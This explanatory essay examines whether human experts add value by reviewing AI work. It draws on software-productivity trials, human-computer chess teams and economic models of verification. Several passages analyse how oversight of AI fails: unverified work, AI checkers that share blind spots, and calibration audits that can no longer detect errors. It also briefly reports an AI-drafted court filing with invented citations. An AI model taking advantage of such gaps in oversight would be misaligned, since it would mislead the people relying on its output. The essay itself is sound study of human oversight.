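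On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants were 25% faster with it and their work scored at least 30% higher. The experiment therefore shows how important it is to recognise whether GPT-4 can handle a task. It can't show how common the tasks GPT-4 handles badly are, because the researchers picked the one they tested, and current models may well be able to do it. None of the three groups was GPT-4 working alone, so the experiment also can't show whether a consultant with GPT-4 does better than either alone.

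### Does AI save experts time?

Other experiments differ on whether AI saves time. Among those Lijo compiled, programmers with AI finished a simple web server in 56% less time, and people doing writing tasks with AI took 40% less time and got better grades. Physicians with AI took two minutes longer per case but reasoned better.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known slowdown, found in a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

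The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was available (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, so an organisation shouldn't rely on its experts' impressions to decide whether AI saves them time.

Checking explains part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing instructions for the AI and waiting for it to respond. Becker and colleagues think the developers' familiarity with their projects contributed to the slowdown, because the AI lacked much of that unwritten knowledge. They caution that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

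Lijo re-analysed the same 246 tasks and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. A typical task took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%. The raw difference was 34%, partly because random assignment happened to put AI on longer tasks. With a method designed for small numbers of developers, the interval around the 19% runs from just below zero to 42%, which weakens the evidence for any slowdown.

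The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Suppose two tasks took 1 and 3 hours with AI, and two similar ones took 2 and 4 hours without it. AI may have saved an hour on both kinds of task, cutting one from 2 hours to 1 and the other from 4 to 3. But the times would be the same if AI had lengthened the first from 2 hours to 3 and cut the second from 4 to 1. Lijo calculates that in METR's data, AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

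### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (between a 38% cut and a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (between a 15% cut and a 9% increase).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Lower pay may also have discouraged some developers from taking part.

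The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed especially important or daunting, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

Timing the work has also become harder. Developers who use agents often do something else while they wait, so they struggle to say how many hours a task took. Completion time also doesn't measure errors. The first trial's closest measure of errors is the time developers spent fixing their code after a colleague had reviewed it. This averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

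### How much faster could reviewed work get?

The speedup of 1.12 times that *GDPval* estimated for GPT-5 assumes that an expert who rejects the first draft does the task herself. She could also ask the model to try again. If each attempt takes M minutes to generate and R minutes to review, and a share w of attempts are good enough, an expert needs 1/w attempts on average. For GPT-5 the expected time is

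(M + R) / w = (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

That is 1.39 times faster than the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. With either method, the expert saves time only if w is above 113.5/404, or 28%. GPT-4o's w was well below that, so using it would have slowed experts down.

A newer result suggests larger savings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, that model's work was as good as the expert's or better in 84.9% of comparisons. The 39% for GPT-5 counts only work that graders rated better, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an expert could reasonably accept a draft as good as her own. If she does, and if drafting and review take as long as they did for GPT-5, the speedups are:

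| Model | Drafts accepted | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3 times | 3.0 times |
| A model that never fails | 100% | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |

GPT-5.5 would already bring the expert most of the way to the limit of 3.6 times. To exceed it, she would have to review faster or leave some drafts unread.

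Experts would redo some drafts unnecessarily. Two experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. When a GPT-5 draft had lost to a person's work, other experts still preferred the draft in about 23% of their ratings. An expert who redid one of those drafts would spend nearly seven hours replacing work that a colleague might have preferred.

The experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts catastrophic, meaning they could do serious harm if used, for example through a wrong diagnosis. The time estimates optimistically assume that the reviewer catches all of these. *GDPval* compared the model's work with the expert's but didn't measure the quality of the model's work after an expert had reviewed it. Its speedups therefore don't show whether an expert working with the model would produce better work than either alone.

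## What did partnerships between chess players and computers show?

Chess games can test whether a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone. The program's suggested move is like a draft, which the player can accept or replace. By the early 2000s the best programs were at least as strong as the best people, so nearly anyone who overruled one was overruling a stronger player. If people still improved on the program's play, they must have had some way of checking moves that they could not judge unaided.

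### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He began to wonder what people and computers could do as partners, and wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had hoped to create "the highest level of chess ever played". He called the idea *advanced chess* and played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the program Fritz 5, and they tied 3–3. Both sides had a person and a program, so the match could not show whether the person added anything.

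*Freestyle chess* came closer to a test because it allowed any kind of help. People could enter alone or in teams, with computers, books or grandmasters, and some entered a computer that played by itself. The main series was eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was also developing Hydra, one of the strongest chess computers of the time.

Hydra did badly in the first tournament. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version that played without human help scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main event and came 24th. A 32-processor version with a human operator scored 4, though its developers had installed it only two days earlier and had not fully tested it. An unknown entrant called ZackS came first with 6.5, a point ahead of everyone else.

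ZackS went on to beat a grandmaster and his strong human partner 2.5–1.5 in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers. Their chess ratings were 1685 and about 1400, and some of the grandmasters in the tournament had ratings 1,000 points higher. The rating system predicts a player's average score per game from the difference D between the opponent's rating and her own:

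1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With D = 1,000 this is about 0.003, so without computers an amateur could expect about three points from 1,000 games.

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human who used a machine less well. The result fits that description, but the two amateurs were weak only at chess. Stephen was a statistician who had played more than 10,000 games on the server using chess programs, and both men were experts in how the programs played.

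One tournament is also weak evidence, and the second, in 2006, suggested the opposite. According to ChessBase, programs dominated it and some operators never intervened. The team running Hydra won, although its operator did not rely on Hydra entirely. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta won the sixth tournament that year, while a 32-processor computer came sixth. Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, was also an expert in the machine.

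The organisers thought people needed more time to be useful. For the third tournament, they lengthened the games to 60 minutes a player plus 15 seconds a move, which ChessBase said was meant to give "the human component" more opportunity for analysis. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* describes plans for games of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, which many players wanted for the same reason.

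### What the person did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). At each important move they did the following:

1. They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the programs agreed on.
2. Each of them took different candidates and explored them in depth with a program.
3. When one of them found a promising line, they looked at it together and compared the verdicts of different programs, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

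Stephen's team had done much of the work for the third game of the final before it began. They switched to an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of games between programs. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game he had found, and replaced the usual move, after which Black was fine according to the opening books of the time. They had gained two minutes on the clock by move 16, and later used their extra time to test which plans worked.

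They also watched their opponent. He played his first few moves immediately and then began taking two or three minutes on each one, so they concluded that he had not prepared for this opening.

Sometimes they overruled the programs. At move 23 nearly every program ranked the same pawn move first, but they moved their queen instead, to force the opponent to put his queen on a worse square before he could advance his centre pawns. A few moves later Fritz rated the position slightly better for the opponent. They went on to win, but one win can't show that the queen move was better than the pawn move.

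The method failed when they ran out of time. They named very complicated positions as their main weakness. In one such game, they spent a long time analyzing a possible knight sacrifice, reached no clear conclusion and soon had a position that was probably lost.

### How a weaker player can check a stronger one

In most of this work, the amateurs checked the program's move by using a second program or making the first one search further, rather than by comparing the move with their own opinion of it.

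A second program helps because different programs make different mistakes. Suppose Shredder chooses a poor move in 5 positions out of 100, and Fritz chooses the same poor move in only one of them. The other four are among the positions where the programs disagree. A team that triages by disagreement, spending most of its time on those positions, has a good chance of finding the four but will probably miss the fifth.

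A longer search helps because a program calculates only a limited number of moves ahead, and anything beyond that *horizon* doesn't affect its evaluation. If a program examined three possibilities at every turn, searching ten turns deeper would multiply its work by 3^10, or about 59,000. A person can instead play one line out on the screen for ten turns and restart the search from there. The search then extends beyond the old horizon, but only along that line, so the person has to choose a line worth the time.

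Jon Edwards gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a 2017 game he played a bishop move that other players and programs had missed, because a short search suggests that it loses a piece. Four moves later, White has a winning bishop sacrifice, which a program can find once someone plays out those moves. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". He only had to suspect that the move deserved a closer look, because a program could help him prove that it worked.

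Both checks help only if the programs have faults that another program or a longer search can expose. These faults became rarer as the programs improved.

### Regan's comparison

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to measure whether teams played better than programs alone. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he took 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Each performance was one entrant's moves in an event, or in a ten-game stretch of a long match, and included at least 100 moves. He then used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger program, to analyse the positions.

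Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 in a ranking by how often moves matched Stockfish's choice. But they did not quite break even on average error, which is how much worse their moves were than Stockfish's choice, according to Stockfish's evaluation.

The two measures can disagree because matching counts how often a player departs from Stockfish's choice, while average error also depends on how much each departure costs. With invented figures:

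| | Moves that match, out of 100 | Average loss on the other moves | Average loss over all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 65 | 0.10 pawns | 0.035 pawns |
| Program alone | 60 | 0.08 pawns | 0.032 pawns |

The team chooses Stockfish's move more often, but its other moves are a little worse, and overall it loses slightly more.

Regan attributes the freestyle entrants' weaker results on error to one group of computer games, long matches run by an organisation called CEGT. These games scored much better on this measure than other computer events. The programs in them had 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, or 3 minutes a move, while freestyle entrants had between 1.75 and 2.75 minutes a move for the same moves. The extra time may explain part of the difference.

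An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. Many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched Rybka 3's just because they had followed those versions' suggestions. Regan repeated the work with Stockfish to remove that bias, and the freestyle teams still led in matching.

He also admits that Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less time than the players had. He compares this analysis to a net that lets most particles through but can still show which of two lakes contains more. The comparison holds if the net misses the same share in both lakes. If the teams' advantage lay in moves that only a long search can justify, a short search would count some of their best moves as errors.

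The economist Tyler Cowen saw Regan's earlier rankings while writing *Average Is Over* (2013). In a passage quoted in New Savanna (2019), he goes beyond them and argues that the best teams' play was too deep for any person or machine alone to evaluate readily. If he is right, no judge could confirm from the moves how deep the play was, and the only evidence would be the results of games between teams and machines.

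Regan's figures cannot show how much the people added, because the freestyle tournaments included computers that played without human help, and teams brought their own hardware, from home computers to machines with many processors. The figures are consistent with freestyle entrants in those years being about as good as the best programs alone, and perhaps better, but they do not show a large human advantage.

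### Correspondence chess

If people need time to contribute, correspondence chess should suit them best. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use computers, and in its championship finals a player has 50 days for every ten moves.

Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which began in 2020, with two more wins than losses. One win came from an opponent's clerical error. The other probably had little to do with his play either, because one opponent, the last-placed player, seems to have dropped out. In the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio[n]*, a member ran a couple of that player's lost games through Stockfish and found the final positions even. No one else in the final won or lost more than two games.

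Winning margins used to be much larger. Edwards notes that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with +12. When he recently analysed his own old games with modern programs, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Players used to win by exploiting such errors, but programs now help both sides avoid most of them.

He still thinks people can find ideas that lie too many moves ahead for a program to find. In one game an opening book recommended castling, and the programs of the time also chose it, because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards realised that the opponent could still block the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and won 56 moves later. But this game and the one with the bishop move were both played before neural networks for evaluating positions made programs much stronger.

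His example from the championship final is less encouraging. He had a four-step plan to make his opponent advance one pawn, square by square, until White could break through. The plan may well have been beyond any program of the time. By his count, forcing the pawn to the square he wanted for the second step took 37 moves. The third step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 50 the rules allow a player to claim a draw. He tried another way, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

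Official ICCF records show how rare decisive games have become:

| World championship final | Began | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | At least 14 of 136, including 3 by default |
| 29th | 2015 | At least 3 of 136 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 10 of 136, all because a player died |
| 34th | 2024 | None so far, with 54% of games finished |

The first two rows come from ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. Both counts are minimums because they include only the losses of the bottom two players in the 24th final and the last-placed player in the 29th. Nickel (2015) reports in *Correspondence Chess* that by 2015 players were drawing 80% to 90% of games in the top tournaments.

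In the 33rd final, nobody won a game by playing better. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins followed the death of Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 29th final. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The other six must already have drawn with Dronov, so they missed a share of the title because they had finished that game early.

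No player lost through bad play in 126 games, so the underlying rate of such losses is probably below about 2.4%. In August 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) reported that every finished game in the 34th final had also been a draw. About 57 of its 105 games had ended. The final has 15 players, and the ICCF had been unable to find 17 who were qualified and willing to take part.

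Players have begun looking for ways to make games decisive again. Nickel proposed that a player who stalemates an opponent should get more than the usual half point. A forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*, mentions a high-level tournament in which the organisers impose the openings, as happens in contests between programs.

### How long did people add value?

Cowen's view has changed. In a November 2013 post, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), he wrote that how much people contributed depended on the time available. In games of 30 or 60 seconds, people had been unable to help for some time. In games of 90 minutes, the best teams had beaten programs playing alone around 2008, but he doubted they still could. Some commentators thought that people still added value when they had a day for each move.

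By February 2024, Cowen had concluded that a computer could do the human partner's job. In his Marginal Revolution blog post *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, he recalls that the job was usually to choose between programs that gave conflicting advice, and that programs had for years been too strong for this to make sense. Newer programs work on different principles and so disagree again, but now a program can choose between them. Cowen cites a system that combines up to ten versions of the program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system played better than AlphaZero alone.

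The writer Gwern Branwen argues that human-computer teams beat programs playing alone for barely a decade, and that this period would have been shorter if more people had worked seriously on chess programs after Deep Blue. After that, in his view, the person became a liability. In Go, he thinks the period lasted a year at best. He also criticises Cowen and Kasparov for using chess to reassure people about work in general.

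In 2017 Kasparov still believed that a computer with the right operator could beat the strongest computer alone. Some correspondence players say a person remains essential, especially in the opening, where the game is too complicated for a program to search far enough ahead. Edwards is more cautious and thinks the main hope left for people may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, as he tried in the final.

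The drawn finals don't settle this disagreement, because every entrant has both a person and a program. People may be adding nothing, they may all be adding about the same amount, or programs may defend so well that a real human contribution no longer wins games. A direct comparison favours the sceptics. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, a computer came first, and the best team with a person came third. But that was one tournament, and its games were much faster than correspondence games. A better test would match correspondence players and their program against the same program running alone on the same hardware.

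In top correspondence chess, people may still affect results most clearly through their slips. Uri Blass, a contributor to the thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), wrote that he would not be surprised if the only win in that final came from somebody miscopying a program's move. Edwards had won a game in the previous final because of a clerical error.

### Why chess is an unusual case

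In chess the rules are fixed and the program is built to achieve exactly what the player wants, so nobody has to check whether it has solved the wrong problem. That check is a large part of reviewing code, and it may be one of the jobs that people do best.

Every game also ends in a clear result, and this quick feedback let Stephen learn each program's weaknesses from thousands of games. Experts in most other fields get such feedback more slowly, if at all, so chess is an unusually good place to learn when to overrule a machine. Even in chess, the advantage teams seem to have had over programs did not last.

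Draws also make it hard to tell what the players contributed. A level position often has several moves that keep the draw, so a player can replace the program's choice with a slightly worse one and still draw. The finals would look much the same whether players were improving on their programs' moves, copying them or making them slightly worse.

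## Does the expert's value depend on being able to verify the machine's work?

A chess player who can't tell which of her program's moves to change adds nothing by approving them, and the same is true of an expert who can't tell which of a machine's drafts are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are right, and the reviewer accepts 95% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. On average she passes on 85.5 right drafts and 9.5 wrong ones, so 90% of the work she approves is right, the same as without her. If she accepts only 50% of the wrong drafts, she passes on 5 of them instead of 9.5, and accuracy rises to 94.5%.

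The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that an approved draft is right = odds before review × (share of right drafts accepted / share of wrong drafts accepted)

Before review, the odds that a draft is right are 9 to 1. If a reviewer accepts 95% of right drafts and 95% of wrong ones, the odds for an accepted draft are still 9 to 1. If the reviewer accepts 95% of right drafts but only 50% of wrong ones, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9, to about 17 to 1. Strictness alone doesn't help, since rejecting half of the right drafts and half of the wrong ones also leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

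A reviewer who can't tell right drafts from wrong ones may still add a little by redoing the drafts she rejects. If she redoes 5 drafts in 100 and always gets them right, she raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. But she could do just as well by redoing five drafts picked at random and reading none of the others.

This is the best argument that an expert's value depends on verification. It is sound, but it applies only when she is accepting or rejecting a finished draft.

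### An economy short of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the same idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In the simplified version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

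The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is good, which is milliseconds for an error a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. A long delay makes verification a greater burden, even if the expert can read the work in an hour, because the expert is answerable for the result until the outcome is known. Experience reduces the burden because an expert can foresee how the result will turn out.

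Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. They verify the result when that costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying it. As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, and machines do those in the right-hand column without anyone checking the work.

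Verification may even become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulations, and lose it over time. If machines take over half of the routine work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of verifying doubles. High wages can also raise the cost. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much.

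Catalini and colleagues conclude that value will move to people who can verify machines' work and to firms that can insure it. Huang and colleagues similarly find that individual workers' skill at checking affects quality only once they start to delegate. *NOVA* (2026) derives a matching result for research, in which the rate of discovery depends mainly on the rate of checking when checking costs far more than generating. The *GDPval* times are 4.5 minutes to draft and 109 to review. If review follows drafting, halving the drafting time would yield 2% more finished drafts an hour, while halving the review time would yield 92% more.

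Some evidence from pay fits the prediction. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that the wage premium for people who evaluate AI is concentrated in tasks that need a lot of judgment and are hard to reduce to rules. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes in a Taipei Times column (2026) that such people may stay scarce because whoever checks the machine still needs the knowledge it was supposed to replace.

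### Where the model is weak

The model partly assumes its conclusion. It counts productive routine work as

people's routine work + verifiable share × machines' work

so machine work that nobody can afford to verify adds nothing. This holds even for a machine that is perfectly aligned, meaning that it does exactly what people intend. The model treats such a machine's unverified work as harmless but also as worthless. In reality, an unread draft that is right nine times in ten is often worth having, and in Lijo's example a machine with an error rate of 0.5% is better left unchecked.

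The formula also leaves out the limit on experts' time, even though the theory depends on it. The verifiable share depends on the cost of checking a task, not on how many drafts arrive. If machines do ten times as much work, the formula gives ten times as much verified work, although experts don't have ten times as many hours to check it. Catalini and colleagues do recognise this limit in their text, where they say experts will have to ration their time and check samples.

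They reject the obvious solution of having AI check AI. If the two systems share the same blind spots, the checker will approve the other's mistakes and managers will feel safer than they are. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but its size is an assumption. In *VeriHarness* (2026), an AI verifier picks the best of ten attempts at a long task, for $1.44 or $3.92 a task depending on the AI model. The results are better on average than a single attempt, but some errors that all ten attempts share survive the check. AI checking can therefore be well worth its price and still miss the errors for which people most need a second opinion.

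If AI checking does work well, human checkers could become less valuable, contrary to the theory. Gan and Gan prove that an organisation's total cost falls as its automated checker improves, when that improvement reduces what extra human skill can add. People can also make work quicker to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader must reconstruct it. If an hour spent making a paper clearer saves ten minutes for each of 50 readers, it saves them 500 minutes in total.

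Economists disagree about whether firms will buy enough verification. Catalini and colleagues think they will buy too little, because each firm bears only part of the harm its errors cause. But in the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners buy more verification than is best for society when the amount of AI is fixed and no risk is common to all firms. That result can change when there is a common risk, because verification then also makes losses less likely. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can help even when adding verification without cutting AI capacity would not.

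Published criticism of Catalini and colleagues has been sharper. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but thought the economic theory was included more "for the performance of theory" than to support them, and suspected that AI had written some of it. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge help from four AI models. *Theory Slop*, a blog post that its author drafted with AI, goes further and calls the paper inconsistent, because a machine as capable as the one the paper describes would not need a person to check it.

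That objection is mistaken because being right is different from being known to be right. A machine could be right every time even if its users had no good reason to believe it. But they do need to check less once they have a long enough record of its work.

*Theory Slop* also objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers can't profit from unverified work, because it would end their careers. Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing suggests that this threat isn't always enough to prevent such work. According to Frey, the opposing lawyers, not the firm's own reviewers, found the invented citations. He adds that a federal judge in Texas now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research.

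### What an expert adds before the draft exists

In the MIT Sloan press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini says human work is shifting to "knowing what to ask and being certain the result is correct". Only the second is verification, and knowing what to ask can be worth more.

Suppose a research group gives a machine 100 problems, of which 20 are worth solving, and it solves 90% of them correctly. The group gets 18 useful results. An expert who found and fixed every error would raise this to 20. An expert who never looked at a solution but chose better problems, so that 40 were worth solving, would raise it to 36.

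The expert must be able to tell good problems from bad ones, which is a different skill from telling good solutions from bad ones. The two skills are related, because she learns which problems were worth choosing partly by seeing how earlier ones turned out. But another person or a proof assistant can check the solutions for her. If a proof assistant checks them, she only has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she meant.

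A better machine might also choose the problems. Catalini and colleagues discuss work by Agrawal and others, who divide human judgment into seeing where something could be improved and knowing which action is best in each situation. Agrawal and his co-authors expect better tools to make flexible human judgment more valuable. Catalini and colleagues reply that machines will learn both kinds of judgment as people find ways to measure the results.

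They add that an expert who recognises good work may not be able to oversee it at scale. She might judge one agent's output well but not have time to review the work of a hundred. This is a good point about checking, but it applies less to choosing problems, since one well-chosen problem can keep a hundred agents busy.

In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls appeals to scope, taste or judgment "mostly cope". He makes exceptions for frontier research, for fields that depend on social agreement, such as politics, and for people who define what is worth caring about. He expects machines to match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade, but the models in the TASTE experiment were still little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

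### Facts and steering while the machine works

A doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a tablet last week, while the medical record still lists it. Telling the machine improves its draft, even if she couldn't have judged the rest of its advice. She needs to know that the fact is true and that it might matter.

Experts find it harder to know what might matter when the machine does the analysis as well. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, contrasts general-purpose AI with older tools that produced a single score. An officer didn't have to check how such a tool worked, only whether its score made sense given everything else she knew. According to the paper, a general-purpose system takes over her analysis, so she can save time only by relaxing her oversight. This is too strong as a general rule, because she can still supply a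 missing fact. But if she hasn't followed the analysis, she is less likely to realise which of the things she knows would change it.

Steering a machine takes more judgment than supplying it with facts. The amateur chess players who won the 2005 freestyle tournament had to pick lines of play worth exploring, though a program could evaluate those lines for them. Similarly, someone supervising an agent has to notice when it is taking the wrong approach. She doesn't need to be able to certify the final result, but if her interventions are no better than random, they will only slow the agent down.

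Machines can take over some of this work by learning from it. Catalini and colleagues use the term *Codifier's Curse* to describe how an expert who corrects a machine creates training data that helps the machine work without her. If a doctor keeps correcting the same omission, the machine will eventually stop making it. But new facts about individual patients arise every day, and the doctor keeps this advantage as long as patients tell her things that nobody records.

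Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should move towards specification, verification and oversight. They find support for this shift in experiments but very little sign of it so far in labour-market data. They also list areas where people have kept an advantage, such as new kinds of problems and long tasks that demand high reliability, but note that the advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

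### Checking an item, a sample or a procedure

An expert who can't judge a draft may still be able to judge where it came from. She can verify three different things:

| What she verifies | What a good result tells her | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| An item, such as one report | This report is probably right | Under pressure, she starts approving everything |
| A sample of reports | How often such reports are wrong | The machine or the work changes after the check |
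| A procedure for producing reports | Reports made this way are usually right | People depart from it or use it for other work |

How much an expert needs to know to verify an item depends on the item. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. Multiplying two factors to see whether they give the right number is a bounded check, and is much easier than finding the factors. Deciding whether an unfamiliar proof is valid is usually an unbounded check, which takes much the same knowledge as proving the theorem. The paper argues that AI is most useful on tasks that lack a bounded check. This is less clearly true now that mathematicians can have an AI write a formal proof and use Lean to check it.

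An expert needs different knowledge to verify a procedure than to verify its output. A hospital manager who can't read a scan can still ask whether the developers tested the AI on patients like the hospital's own, who determined the right answers, and whether the software has changed since the test.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, defend relying on such evidence on philosophical grounds. They start from *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They treat the person and the machine, working together in a fixed way, as a single process. If that process is reliable, a patient or a regulator is justified in accepting its answer, even if she can't check it herself.

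Ferrario and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

1. **Its record.** This covers the pair's accuracy, the kinds of error it makes, and how well the person corrects the machine.
2. **Its fit with the standards of the field.** A process that predicts the wrong thing accurately fails here, as does one that nobody has tested on the people it will serve.
3. **The practices around it.** These include training, monitoring, clear responsibility, and a way of handling software updates.

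On this view, a history of complementarity, in which the person and machine together did better than either alone, is evidence of reliability but doesn't guarantee it. If the person is right 52% of the time, the machine 54% and the pair 56%, the pair is complementary but still wrong 44% of the time. Reliability doesn't require complementarity either. Nobody can improve on a machine that never makes a mistake, but a person who always deferred to it would be part of a reliable process.

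The argument explains why an outsider may trust the pair, but not why the expert herself is valuable. In that last case, she defers to a perfect machine and so adds nothing to its accuracy. Any value she has must come from something else, for example noticing that an update has made the machine less accurate.

The argument also doesn't remove the need to verify items, because somebody had to know the right answers to compile the record. Breast screening gets these answers from cancer registries, but some fields can't get them in time. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

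Records also go out of date. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies audits of calibration, which measure the gap between a machine's stated confidence and how often it is right. An audit stays valid for as long as the gap takes to grow by the tolerated amount. If a hospital tolerates a gap of 2 percentage points and the gap grows by half a point a month, it needs a new audit every four months.

These audits become less informative as machines improve. The paper's formula implies that, with 14,000 cases whose answers are known, the smallest gap an audit can detect is larger than the machine's error rate once that rate falls below about 0.8%. Below that point, users can't confirm that the machine's confidence scores are a good guide to its remaining errors.

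Harm can also grow while samples show fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives. A sample would show the lower error rate, but the number of harmful approvals would rise by half.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining different forms of oversight according to the stakes. A person can approve each decision, step in when something unusual happens, or set the objectives and review overall performance. Nobody can approve every action an agent takes on a long task, but someone who reviews only overall performance finds out late about harm to individuals.

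### Can an expert add value by taking responsibility?

After a machine finishes, people still have to deal with complaints and unusual cases. An expert can often do this without finding the error herself, because the person it affected points it out. But she can't rely on complaints alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may not complain if they don't know how or fear the consequences, and recommends that a different person reconsider each case.

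Somebody also has to pay for errors. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell guaranteed results, which they call *liability as a service*. Suppose a firm guarantees 1,000 reports, 1% are wrong, and each wrong one costs the client $10,000. If the firm charges $100 a report, it breaks even on claims without having to know which ten reports are wrong. But it does need to know the error rate, because if 3% are wrong, it loses an average of $200 a report.

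So a guarantor needs to verify only a sample. She also needs money to pay compensation, and an insurance company has more of it than a radiologist does. A guarantee compensates the ten clients but doesn't prevent the wrong reports, unless the threat of paying makes the firm choose a better machine or check more carefully.

Clients may want more than compensation. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a cheap machine-made report isn't yet usable in an organisation where somebody has to defend it, because defending it can take expert judgment. An expert can supply that judgment by explaining the report's assumptions and answering questions about it. If the report is hard to defend only because nobody has built good evaluation tools, better tools will reduce the need for her.

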